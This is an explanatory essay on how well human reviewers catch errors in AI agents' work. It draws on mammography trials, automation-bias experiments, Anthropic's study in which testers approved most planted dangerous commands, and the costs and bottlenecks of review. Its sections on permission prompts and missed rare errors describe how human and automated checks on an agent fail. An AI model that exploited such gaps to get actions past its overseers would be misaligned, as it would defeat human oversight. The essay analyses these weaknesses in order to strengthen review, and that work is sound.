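The effect on missed cancers is less certain. The trial showed that the AI-supported method was not appreciably worse for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but didn't establish that it was better. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have caused no symptoms for years, or ever.

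In an interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that about 7% of mammograms had a risk score of 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers (85%) found in the AI group by then. Among the 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers.

An insurer shouldn't expect the same from its agent, mainly because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The score determined whether a mammogram got a second reading, whereas selective review releases most cases without anyone reading them. If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, screening would have missed another 36 cancers, or 15% of those it found.

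The score also came from a system trained for one narrow task on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 cancers with biopsy results. An agent's stated confidence usually isn't backed by comparable training, and the agent's work varies much more. The radiologists also saw the scores and, for higher-risk mammograms, marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the benefit of choosing cases from the benefit of these hints. Lång and colleagues add that the trial involved one centre, one AI system and mostly experienced readers.

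Most importantly, a mammogram often contains visible evidence of the cancer, while a claim form contains no evidence of an unrecorded waiver. Some mammograms also lack such evidence. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no abnormality in 82 cases, so a more careful reader would probably not have helped in those.

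A better AI model doesn't necessarily help with these cases either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. That is still far more than chance, which suggests that a trained model can detect traces of some errors that look ordinary to people.

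### Looking among the released cases

Reviewers can find errors that the score doesn't flag only by checking cases it lets through, which a random audit does directly. Suppose the insurer has released 8,000 claims, 150 of them wrong, and an examiner checks 200 at random. About four of the 200 will be wrong, and an examiner who recognises 80% of errors will find about three. The insurer can then estimate how many errors its review process misses.

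A small audit can easily miss a rare exception. If a waiver affects 20 of the 8,000 claims, an audit of 200 has only a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Over five such audits, each of a similar batch, the chance rises to about 92%. The audits correct few errors directly, but after a single discovery the insurer can search for every claim under the same waiver and reopen it.

The auditor also needs information that the agent didn't have. If she checks a refusal only against the manual, she will uphold it, so she has to call the customer or ask the claims manager whether any special arrangements apply.

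Complaints take less work to collect and often bring exactly this kind of information. A flood victim may write that her neighbour's claim, filed on the same day, was paid. But they give a distorted picture of the errors, because people complain about wrong refusals but rarely about wrong payments, and a customer who has never heard of the waiver may accept the letter.

Later outcomes provide another check. An insurer can compare its agent's decisions with successful appeals and court rulings, and a finance department can compare its agent's forecasts with actual sales. Developers can also use confirmed errors to improve the score. The developers of the MASAI system trained it partly on earlier mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had missed.

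Outcomes can take a long time to appear. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count its interval cancers. If an insurer waited that long to evaluate an agent, it would probably have replaced the agent by then.

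## What human reviewers catch and miss

Selective review reduces errors only if the reviewer notices that a decision is wrong. In a large recent experiment, people supervising a coding agent caught 13.6% of errors, well below the 80% that an insurer might assume its examiner fixes.

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on what she knows, what she sees, how often errors occur, how much time she has and whether she has already formed a view of the case. It also depends on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

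### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check. Users approved 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the software changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

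Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or about 14%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing so many in a row.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic check blocked in this study. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so their score is a poor estimate of how well an examiner would do when reading finished decisions about customers they know are real. Still, the difference between catching 13.6% and 80% of the errors reviewed is large. If 10,000 cases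 contained 500 errors and 350 of those reached a reviewer, about 450 errors would remain at the lower rate, compared with 220 at the higher one.

Users paid more attention when Claude presented a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Some may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because they found an error. But a plan describes the whole job, and users know best what they wanted.

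Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, told The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He predicted that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and pretty quickly a poor one. In June 2026, several outlets reported that Amazon had lost faith in human approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* and Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, both draw on this interview, but their headlines are stronger than what Brandwine said.

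Brandwine compared them to emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He presented the underlying idea, that organisations get used to taking shortcuts, at an Amazon conference in 2017, so it is an argument from other workplaces rather than a finding about AI agents. The decline among Anthropic's testers does fit it well.

As Hembree points out, Amazon also sells services for running agents, and customers can run many more of them if nobody has to approve each step. Amazon's alternative is to give every agent its own identity, narrow permissions and a complete log, and to hold the person who deployed it responsible. An insurer that did this would know who was responsible for wrongly refusing the flood claim. But it wouldn't catch the refusal, because the agent has permission to refuse late claims.

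### Doctors checking a diagnosis

Medical experiments give reviewers more time, and researchers can compare their answers with a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

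| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time. All the readers could see the mammogram, so they weren't short of evidence. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder than average, which would exaggerate the drop, but that probably doesn't explain most of it.

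Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

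Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss in them was about 28 points.

But not all of that loss comes from automation bias. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares wrong advice with right advice. A doctor who ignored a wrong suggestion would still tend to score lower than a colleague whose AI suggested the correct diagnosis.

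In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats, with any mistakes left in.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
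|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (possibly chance) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (possibly chance) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Reasoning step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column gives separate ranges for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it wasn't. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list, the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where its first choice was wrong, but radiologists usually still gave the wrong first choice. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should encourage second thoughts.

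In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. This gives little support to the study's conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better overall, perhaps because GPT-4 was right slightly more often in that format, or because the reasoning persuaded them to accept correct answers. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for GPT-4's correctness, so persuasion probably played a part.

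All these figures rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the wrong cases differed between formats. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes unaided.

Reviewers who know the subject well gain less from AI and depend on it less. In the 2025 study *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains.

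### Errors that anyone could look up

A fabricated court citation is easy to detect by looking up the case, yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained them. The number has grown every year despite better models and penalties from judges. Some of the filers were lawyers, and others were representing themselves.

These fabrications show that people often skip a simple check when a document looks finished, but they include only the ones that reached a court, so we can't tell from them what share lawyers catch beforehand. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that programmers face a similar problem because models write code that looks plausible even when faulty. An experienced reviewer can often spot a human colleague's fault by thinking about the problem differently, but faulty AI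 code gives her fewer reasons to be suspicious.

One remedy is to have software check the citations. Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that nearly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Following up on every warning will help a lawyer catch more errors, but a lawyer who gets used to false alarms may end up like Brandwine's emergency-room staff. Newer models would probably raise fewer false alarms.

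### When errors become rare

In the Pakistani trial, half of the suggestions given to one group of doctors were wrong, as were nearly a third in the main part of the mammogram study. An examiner who reviews a good agent's work will see far fewer errors, which could make each one harder to catch.

In the classic study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

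Reviewers miss some things because they answer too quickly, rather than because they look and fail to see them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who have answered "nothing there" many times may press the button before they finish looking. But forcing people to slow down hasn't solved the problem.

Searchers also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An examiner who finds miscounted dates every day could therefore become very good at spotting them and still overlook a waiver that matters once in two years.

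People sometimes conclude that better models will make human review fail. That is only half right. Suppose an examiner reads 1,000 decisions and misses errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured:

- If 500 decisions are wrong, she misses 7% of them, or 35.
- If ten decisions are wrong, she misses 30% of them, or three.

The reviewer misses a larger share of the better agent's errors, but far fewer errors get past her. Her review also accomplishes less, since she now corrects seven decisions instead of 465. The danger is that the insurer, seeing so few corrections, will assume she would have caught any serious problem and let the agent decide larger claims.

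Reading a claims file differs from searching an image, so miss rates in an office may not match these exactly. Anthropic's experiment, the closest thing to a direct test with an agent, included one dangerous command per session, so a tester who reached it after 50 harmless prompts had seen an error rate of about 2%.

### When the reviewer lacks the same fact

Paying closer attention won't help a reviewer catch an error if she lacks the information needed to recognise it. An examiner who hasn't heard of the flood waiver can check the agent's dates and look up the 30-day limit, find both correct, and still miss the error.

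*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates this with AI models as the reviewers. In one experiment, Claude reviewed five short programs with textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and found every bug in every run. A second set of programs had code that was wrong only under the conventions of a particular field. One program divided an insurance premium by 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days. Another scheduled aircraft maintenance only after the plane had reached both a set number of hours and a set number of flights, when either should have been enough. In a further experiment with four models, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. These percentages are rough because each experiment used only five programs. A person who had never worked in aviation would presumably do no better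 than the models on the maintenance rule.

According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon attributed an incident that led to lost orders to an engineer who followed an AI agent's advice. The agent had inferred the advice from an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer evidently didn't know that the wiki was wrong. Amazon responded by adding reviews by senior engineers, who are more likely to know such things. This response is somewhat at odds with the headlines about Amazon giving up on human review.

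Giving an examiner missing facts can help more than getting her to pay closer attention. Suppose 100 errors reach her, of which 60 are slips and 40 are due to exceptions she has never heard of. If she catches 80% of the slips and none of the others, she catches 48 errors. With closer attention she might catch 90% of the slips, for a total of 54. If the insurer instead told her about enough of the exceptions to catch half of the other 40 errors, she would catch 68.

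Summaries can also omit facts that the company does have on file. A reader can question a doubtful statement, but she can't see what the summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore proposes showing lawyers likely omissions as well as claims the testimony doesn't support. This should help when the missing fact is in the transcript, but it can't recover a waiver that nobody wrote down.

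### Does adding a person help at all?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The situations where they have to take over also tend to be the difficult ones.

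Her argument was about industrial plants and aircraft, but it also applies to local knowledge. If the agent takes over nearly all the claims, the examiner may stop attending the meetings where the manager announces waivers.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test the value of combining people with AI more generally. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

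This makes sense for review, because an examiner who is right less often than the agent will improve its decisions only if she can tell when to overrule it. Otherwise, she may replace correct decisions with wrong ones. But a person who knows a relevant fact that the agent lacks can tell when to overrule it, and an average over many kinds of experiment is weak evidence about that case.

### Measures that might improve review

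Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments mostly tested bad versions of it. They might say that an examiner shouldn't spend all day approving summaries, and that she should form her own view first, see the original records, have a manageable workload and know the business. The company can also test her with planted errors or add a second reader. Only some of these measures have good evidence behind them.

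In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American clinicians diagnose written cases with help from a version of GPT-4. Clinicians in one group formed their own view first, scoring 75% alone and then 82% with the AI's help. Those in the other group saw the AI's analysis first and scored 85%. The three-point difference could be chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

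The AI scored 87% by itself, so clinicians who relied on it usually got good advice. This limits what the result shows about independent judgement. An independent view should help most when the AI is wrong, and the trial included no planted errors. When clinicians who answered first then saw the AI's comments, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

When clinicians in the trial answered first, the AI read their answers before giving an opinion that was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI was anchoring on the clinician. An insurer that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the examiner's view from the agent as well as the agent's view from the examiner.

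**Warning about doubtful cases.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable three other models considered each suggestion. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

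This is encouraging, although it's unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the general warning. The traffic light is a second AI check, so it would probably show green for the flood refusal.

**Planting errors.** Airport X-ray software occasionally adds a fake weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always or often contained one, and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms.

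But the benefit didn't transfer well to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the planted displays helped more with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Planted date errors would probably make an examiner better at finding date errors, but not at finding unknown waivers. Results are also weaker outside the laboratory, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases in breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

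Planted errors are still useful for measuring how many errors a reviewer misses. Without them, an insurer knows how many errors its examiner caught but not how many she overlooked. If she catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the insurer can no longer assume that she catches 80%.

If two readers each miss 30% of errors independently, only 9% of errors get past both. Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second reader helps in practice. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies for missed rare targets, including pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and that it also raised false alarms. A more recent experiment cited by Becker and colleagues found a benefit from a second reader.

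According to Anthropic's figures, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked, but only six of the 116 (5%) that it let through. The commands that the software missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too, which suggests why a second check can add less than expected. Adding a human check to the automatic one would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

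**Reducing the workload.** Good review probably requires more time, especially for complicated files, but more time doesn't make people question an answer that looks right. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session but still missed 83% of the dangerous commands then. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case on average and still did worse when the suggestions were wrong.

Showing reviewers the original records isn't enough to ensure that they catch errors. The radiologists in both imaging studies saw the original scans and often accepted wrong suggestions anyway. But some checks require access to the original records. Liu and colleagues point out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage in verifying citations. An examiner also needs permission to open the manager's mailbox if that is where the waiver is.

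**Choosing reviewers who know the exceptions** is probably the most promising measure, but it has the least direct evidence. Experience clearly helped in the mammogram study, and familiarity with the project helped METR's maintainers judge software fixes. But in the trials with doctors, the reviewers and the AI worked from the same cases. None of the trials tested a reviewer who knew a decisive local fact that the AI lacked. Knowing such a fact is the main reason to expect a reviewer to catch the flood refusal.

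Researchers could test this by giving an agent a set of claims governed by an exception it hasn't seen and telling a random half of the examiners about the exception a month before the review. The delay matters because an examiner who heard about it on the morning of the review would be looking for it.

### Rules that require oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. He also argues that these policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because a human reviewer appears to take care of the risk and may get the blame when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works before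 relying on it, and submit both to public review.

Green's paper predates most of the experiments on language models, but their results mostly support his doubts about reviewers. The results don't show that oversight is always useless, and his proposal allows it where there is good evidence for it. An insurer could follow the same principle by planting errors and publishing the share its examiners catch.

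Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse a decision, and stop the system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that settles property claims may not count as high-risk, since the Act's high-risk entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

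Article 14 does not specify how to establish that oversight is effective, and it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output and the wrong suggestions still lowered their scores.

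## What review costs and when it saves work

Checking an agent's work can take so long that the reviewer might as well have done the job herself. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated when this happens on GDPval, their test of professional tasks. They imagined a professional who tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

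- M is the time the AI takes.
- R is the time she takes to review its output.
- w is the share of outputs she accepts.
- H is the time the job takes her without AI.

On the 220 published tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%, so the expected time was

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Using GPT-5 and reviewing its output is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. GPT-5 produced its output 90 times as fast as the professional, but she loses most of that advantage because she has to check everything and redo more than half of it. With the older GPT-4o, which had a w of 12.5%, the job took an hour longer than it would have without AI.

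Trying the AI saves time only if the expected time is less than H, which means that

w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

| | Share accepted | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 min | 0.87 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 min | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 min | 1.12 |
| Illustration | 85% | 174 min | 2.3 |
| Illustration | 100% | 114 min | 3.6 |

The last two rows are illustrations that keep GPT-5's speed and change only the share of outputs accepted. Even if every output were good, the speed-up couldn't exceed about 3.6 unless review got faster. At 95% acceptance, eliminating the remaining bad outputs would save 20 minutes per job, while halving the review time would save almost 55.

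The price of the AI hardly matters here, because GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, compared with $86 for the review. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) warns finance chiefs that a cheaper model may need more attempts or more human review. OpenAI earns more when customers choose expensive models, but these figures support the warning.

The professional could also ask the AI to try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, her expected time would be (M + R) / w, or about 291 minutes with GPT-5, a speed-up of 1.39. The break-even point is still 28%. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the benefit, because she can improve her instructions after each failure. But some tasks are beyond a model, and she would keep reviewing failed attempts at those.

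### How solid the inputs are

Whether review saves work depends on what counts as acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues use a strict standard, defining w as the share of outputs that graders rated better than the professional's own. They also asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing outputs were. About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% or so were unfit for use. In 23% of cases, the experts preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining half or so were usable but weaker than the professional's.

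If she redid only the unusable and catastrophic outputs, she would redo about 18% of the jobs instead of 61%, and the speed-up would rise to about 2.2. But she would accept a lot of work she could have done better.

The review time is uncertain too. It comes from graders who were comparing submissions for a task they had not seen before. A manager who wrote the request might be quicker, but someone who has to sign the work may want to check every figure, while the graders only had to rank it. The working time of 404 minutes is based on professionals' own estimates, and another table in the same paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for these tasks. Using that average would lower the break-even point to about 20%.

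Averages also don't show which jobs are quick to do but slow to check. If an examiner needs 30 minutes to decide a claim herself and 20 minutes to check the agent's decision properly, the agent saves her time only when she can accept more than two-thirds of its decisions.

### Repairs, and errors in human work

The formula assumes that she throws away a rejected output and starts again, but often she could repair it. If repairs took half as long as the full job, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.7, and even GPT-4o would save time. Many of GPT-5's faults look quick to repair. In the later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons for preferring one submission to another. Graders faulted 5.1% of all GPT-5's outputs for broken formatting, 5.4% for missing content and 2.2% for factual errors. Factual errors may be undercounted, though, because graders can only report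 the faults they notice, and a wrong number is harder to notice than broken formatting.

Correcting an AI's work can take much of the effort that the AI was supposed to save. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude chose the most relevant papers and summarised them. The result seemed competent at first, but it had faults that only someone who knew the field could spot, and fixing them meant reading the papers.

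The formula is also biased against the AI in one respect, because it includes no review time for human work. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes checking the professional's own version, the job would take 513 minutes without AI, GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.2, and the break-even point would fall to 22%.

Human work can need checking too, so it isn't safe to assume the human version is correct. In a test described by Barton (2026) in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified accounting tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. However, Barton works for Mercor, which sells data to AI developers, and the chart comparing the accountants with Claude covers only four well-defined tasks.

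### What a missed error costs

The most serious omission is that the formula treats every bad output as one that the reviewer catches. In money, the average job costs $361 without AI and about $307 with GPT-5, including review and rework, so the AI saves $54. Let q be the share of jobs in which a severe error gets past the reviewer, and L the loss it causes. Ignoring severe errors in human work, the AI saves money only if

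q × L < $54

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, so at most about 1.8% of all its outputs were catastrophic failures. If the reviewer misses a fifth of these failures, the saving disappears once each missed failure costs about $15,000. If she misses as large a share as the testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the saving disappears at about $3,400 per missed failure.

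If a better model raised acceptance to 85%, the saving would be $220 per job, so the company could absorb four times the expected loss. But the company may use that margin to give the agent more consequential work.

Careless review also looks like progress in this formula, because it lowers R and raises w. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each job and accepts everything appears to work 28 times as fast as someone without AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming can be rational for a conscientious reviewer if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. In the research it covers, people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

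### A company that doubled its output

If AI makes work quick to produce but not to check, review should become the limit on how much a company gets done. The best test so far comes from a software company whose technology chief told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before the company adopts them.

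The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because other things also changed at the company, He and colleagues give a range for AI's effect, estimating that it multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

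| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Based on these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, and most of the additional load went into approvals without a comment. So each person seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, while the amount of code tripled.

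Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times for pull requests recovered only because more of them skipped this kind of review.

Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The number of reversals per developer grew by an estimated 1.4 times, but overall output grew faster. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, or AI reviewers may have replaced it well. It is also possible that defects have gone unnoticed. Reversals are a coarse measure, because developers reverse only the failures they notice and can fix that way. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder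 to maintain, so they can't rule out that quality fell.

Review did not stop this company's output from doubling, because the company allowed human review to decrease. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the AI's output. It expects them to automate low-risk checks rather than keep hiring reviewers, which is roughly what happened here. Whether that was a good decision depends on errors the company wasn't measuring.

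### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at whether extra code turns into finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The effects shrank at almost every step towards a finished product:

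| Measure | Increase with all AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

They attribute this to the fact that people still have to review the code and launch the product. To estimate how strong the bottleneck is, they fitted a model of production in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The best fit had an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean output and effort have to be combined in fixed proportions, so 0.25 means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage.

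The pattern is consistent with people being the bottleneck, but nobody measured how long their work took. AI's effect drops most between lines of code and commits, before anyone else reviews the work, and part of that drop may only mean that AI writes wordier code. The effect falls again after developers open a pull request, which is when review happens, but testing and decisions about what to release happen then too. A release also bundles many changes, so a team can write twice as much code and still release once a month. And the estimate for releases covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI, a much smaller group than the one used to estimate the effect on commits.

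Customer demand may be another limit, since faster review wouldn't help an app that nobody wants. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace.

The load on people who supervise agents is probably still growing. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, while people still set priorities and judged results. If an agent produced only as much in a day as a person, and checking took as long relative to the work as it did in GDPval, review would fill more than 80% of each researcher's day. Much of that agent time may go into running experiments that need little reading, but OpenAI's researchers presumably don't check everything as closely as GDPval's graders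 did.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Few studies outside software measure both the increase in output and the effect on reviewers. GDPval's review times are some of the best evidence, since most of its 44 occupations are outside programming.

Studies of AI drafting often report only the stage that the AI speeds up. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) found that a tool called AutoIND cut drafting time by about 97% for applications to test new drugs. Experts still had to correct the terminology and check that the documents were complete. If drafting took half the total time, a 97% cut in drafting time would reduce the total by a little less than half.

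Scientific publishing has a problem much like the software company's, because volunteers review most papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites estimates that researchers produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after they adopted language models. It also presents its own mathematical model, in which making papers easier to write can eventually reduce the amount of verified knowledge, even if editors make the best possible decisions. In the model, reviewers volunteer according to how much their time seems to contribute, and the loss gets worse if some of them withdraw. The model shows how a shortage could develop but doesn't establish that one has.

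AI could do some of the reviewing. When AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to its human ones, 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But 49.4% thought the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review changed their view of the paper. Reviews like these may improve the result without saving human reviewers much time.

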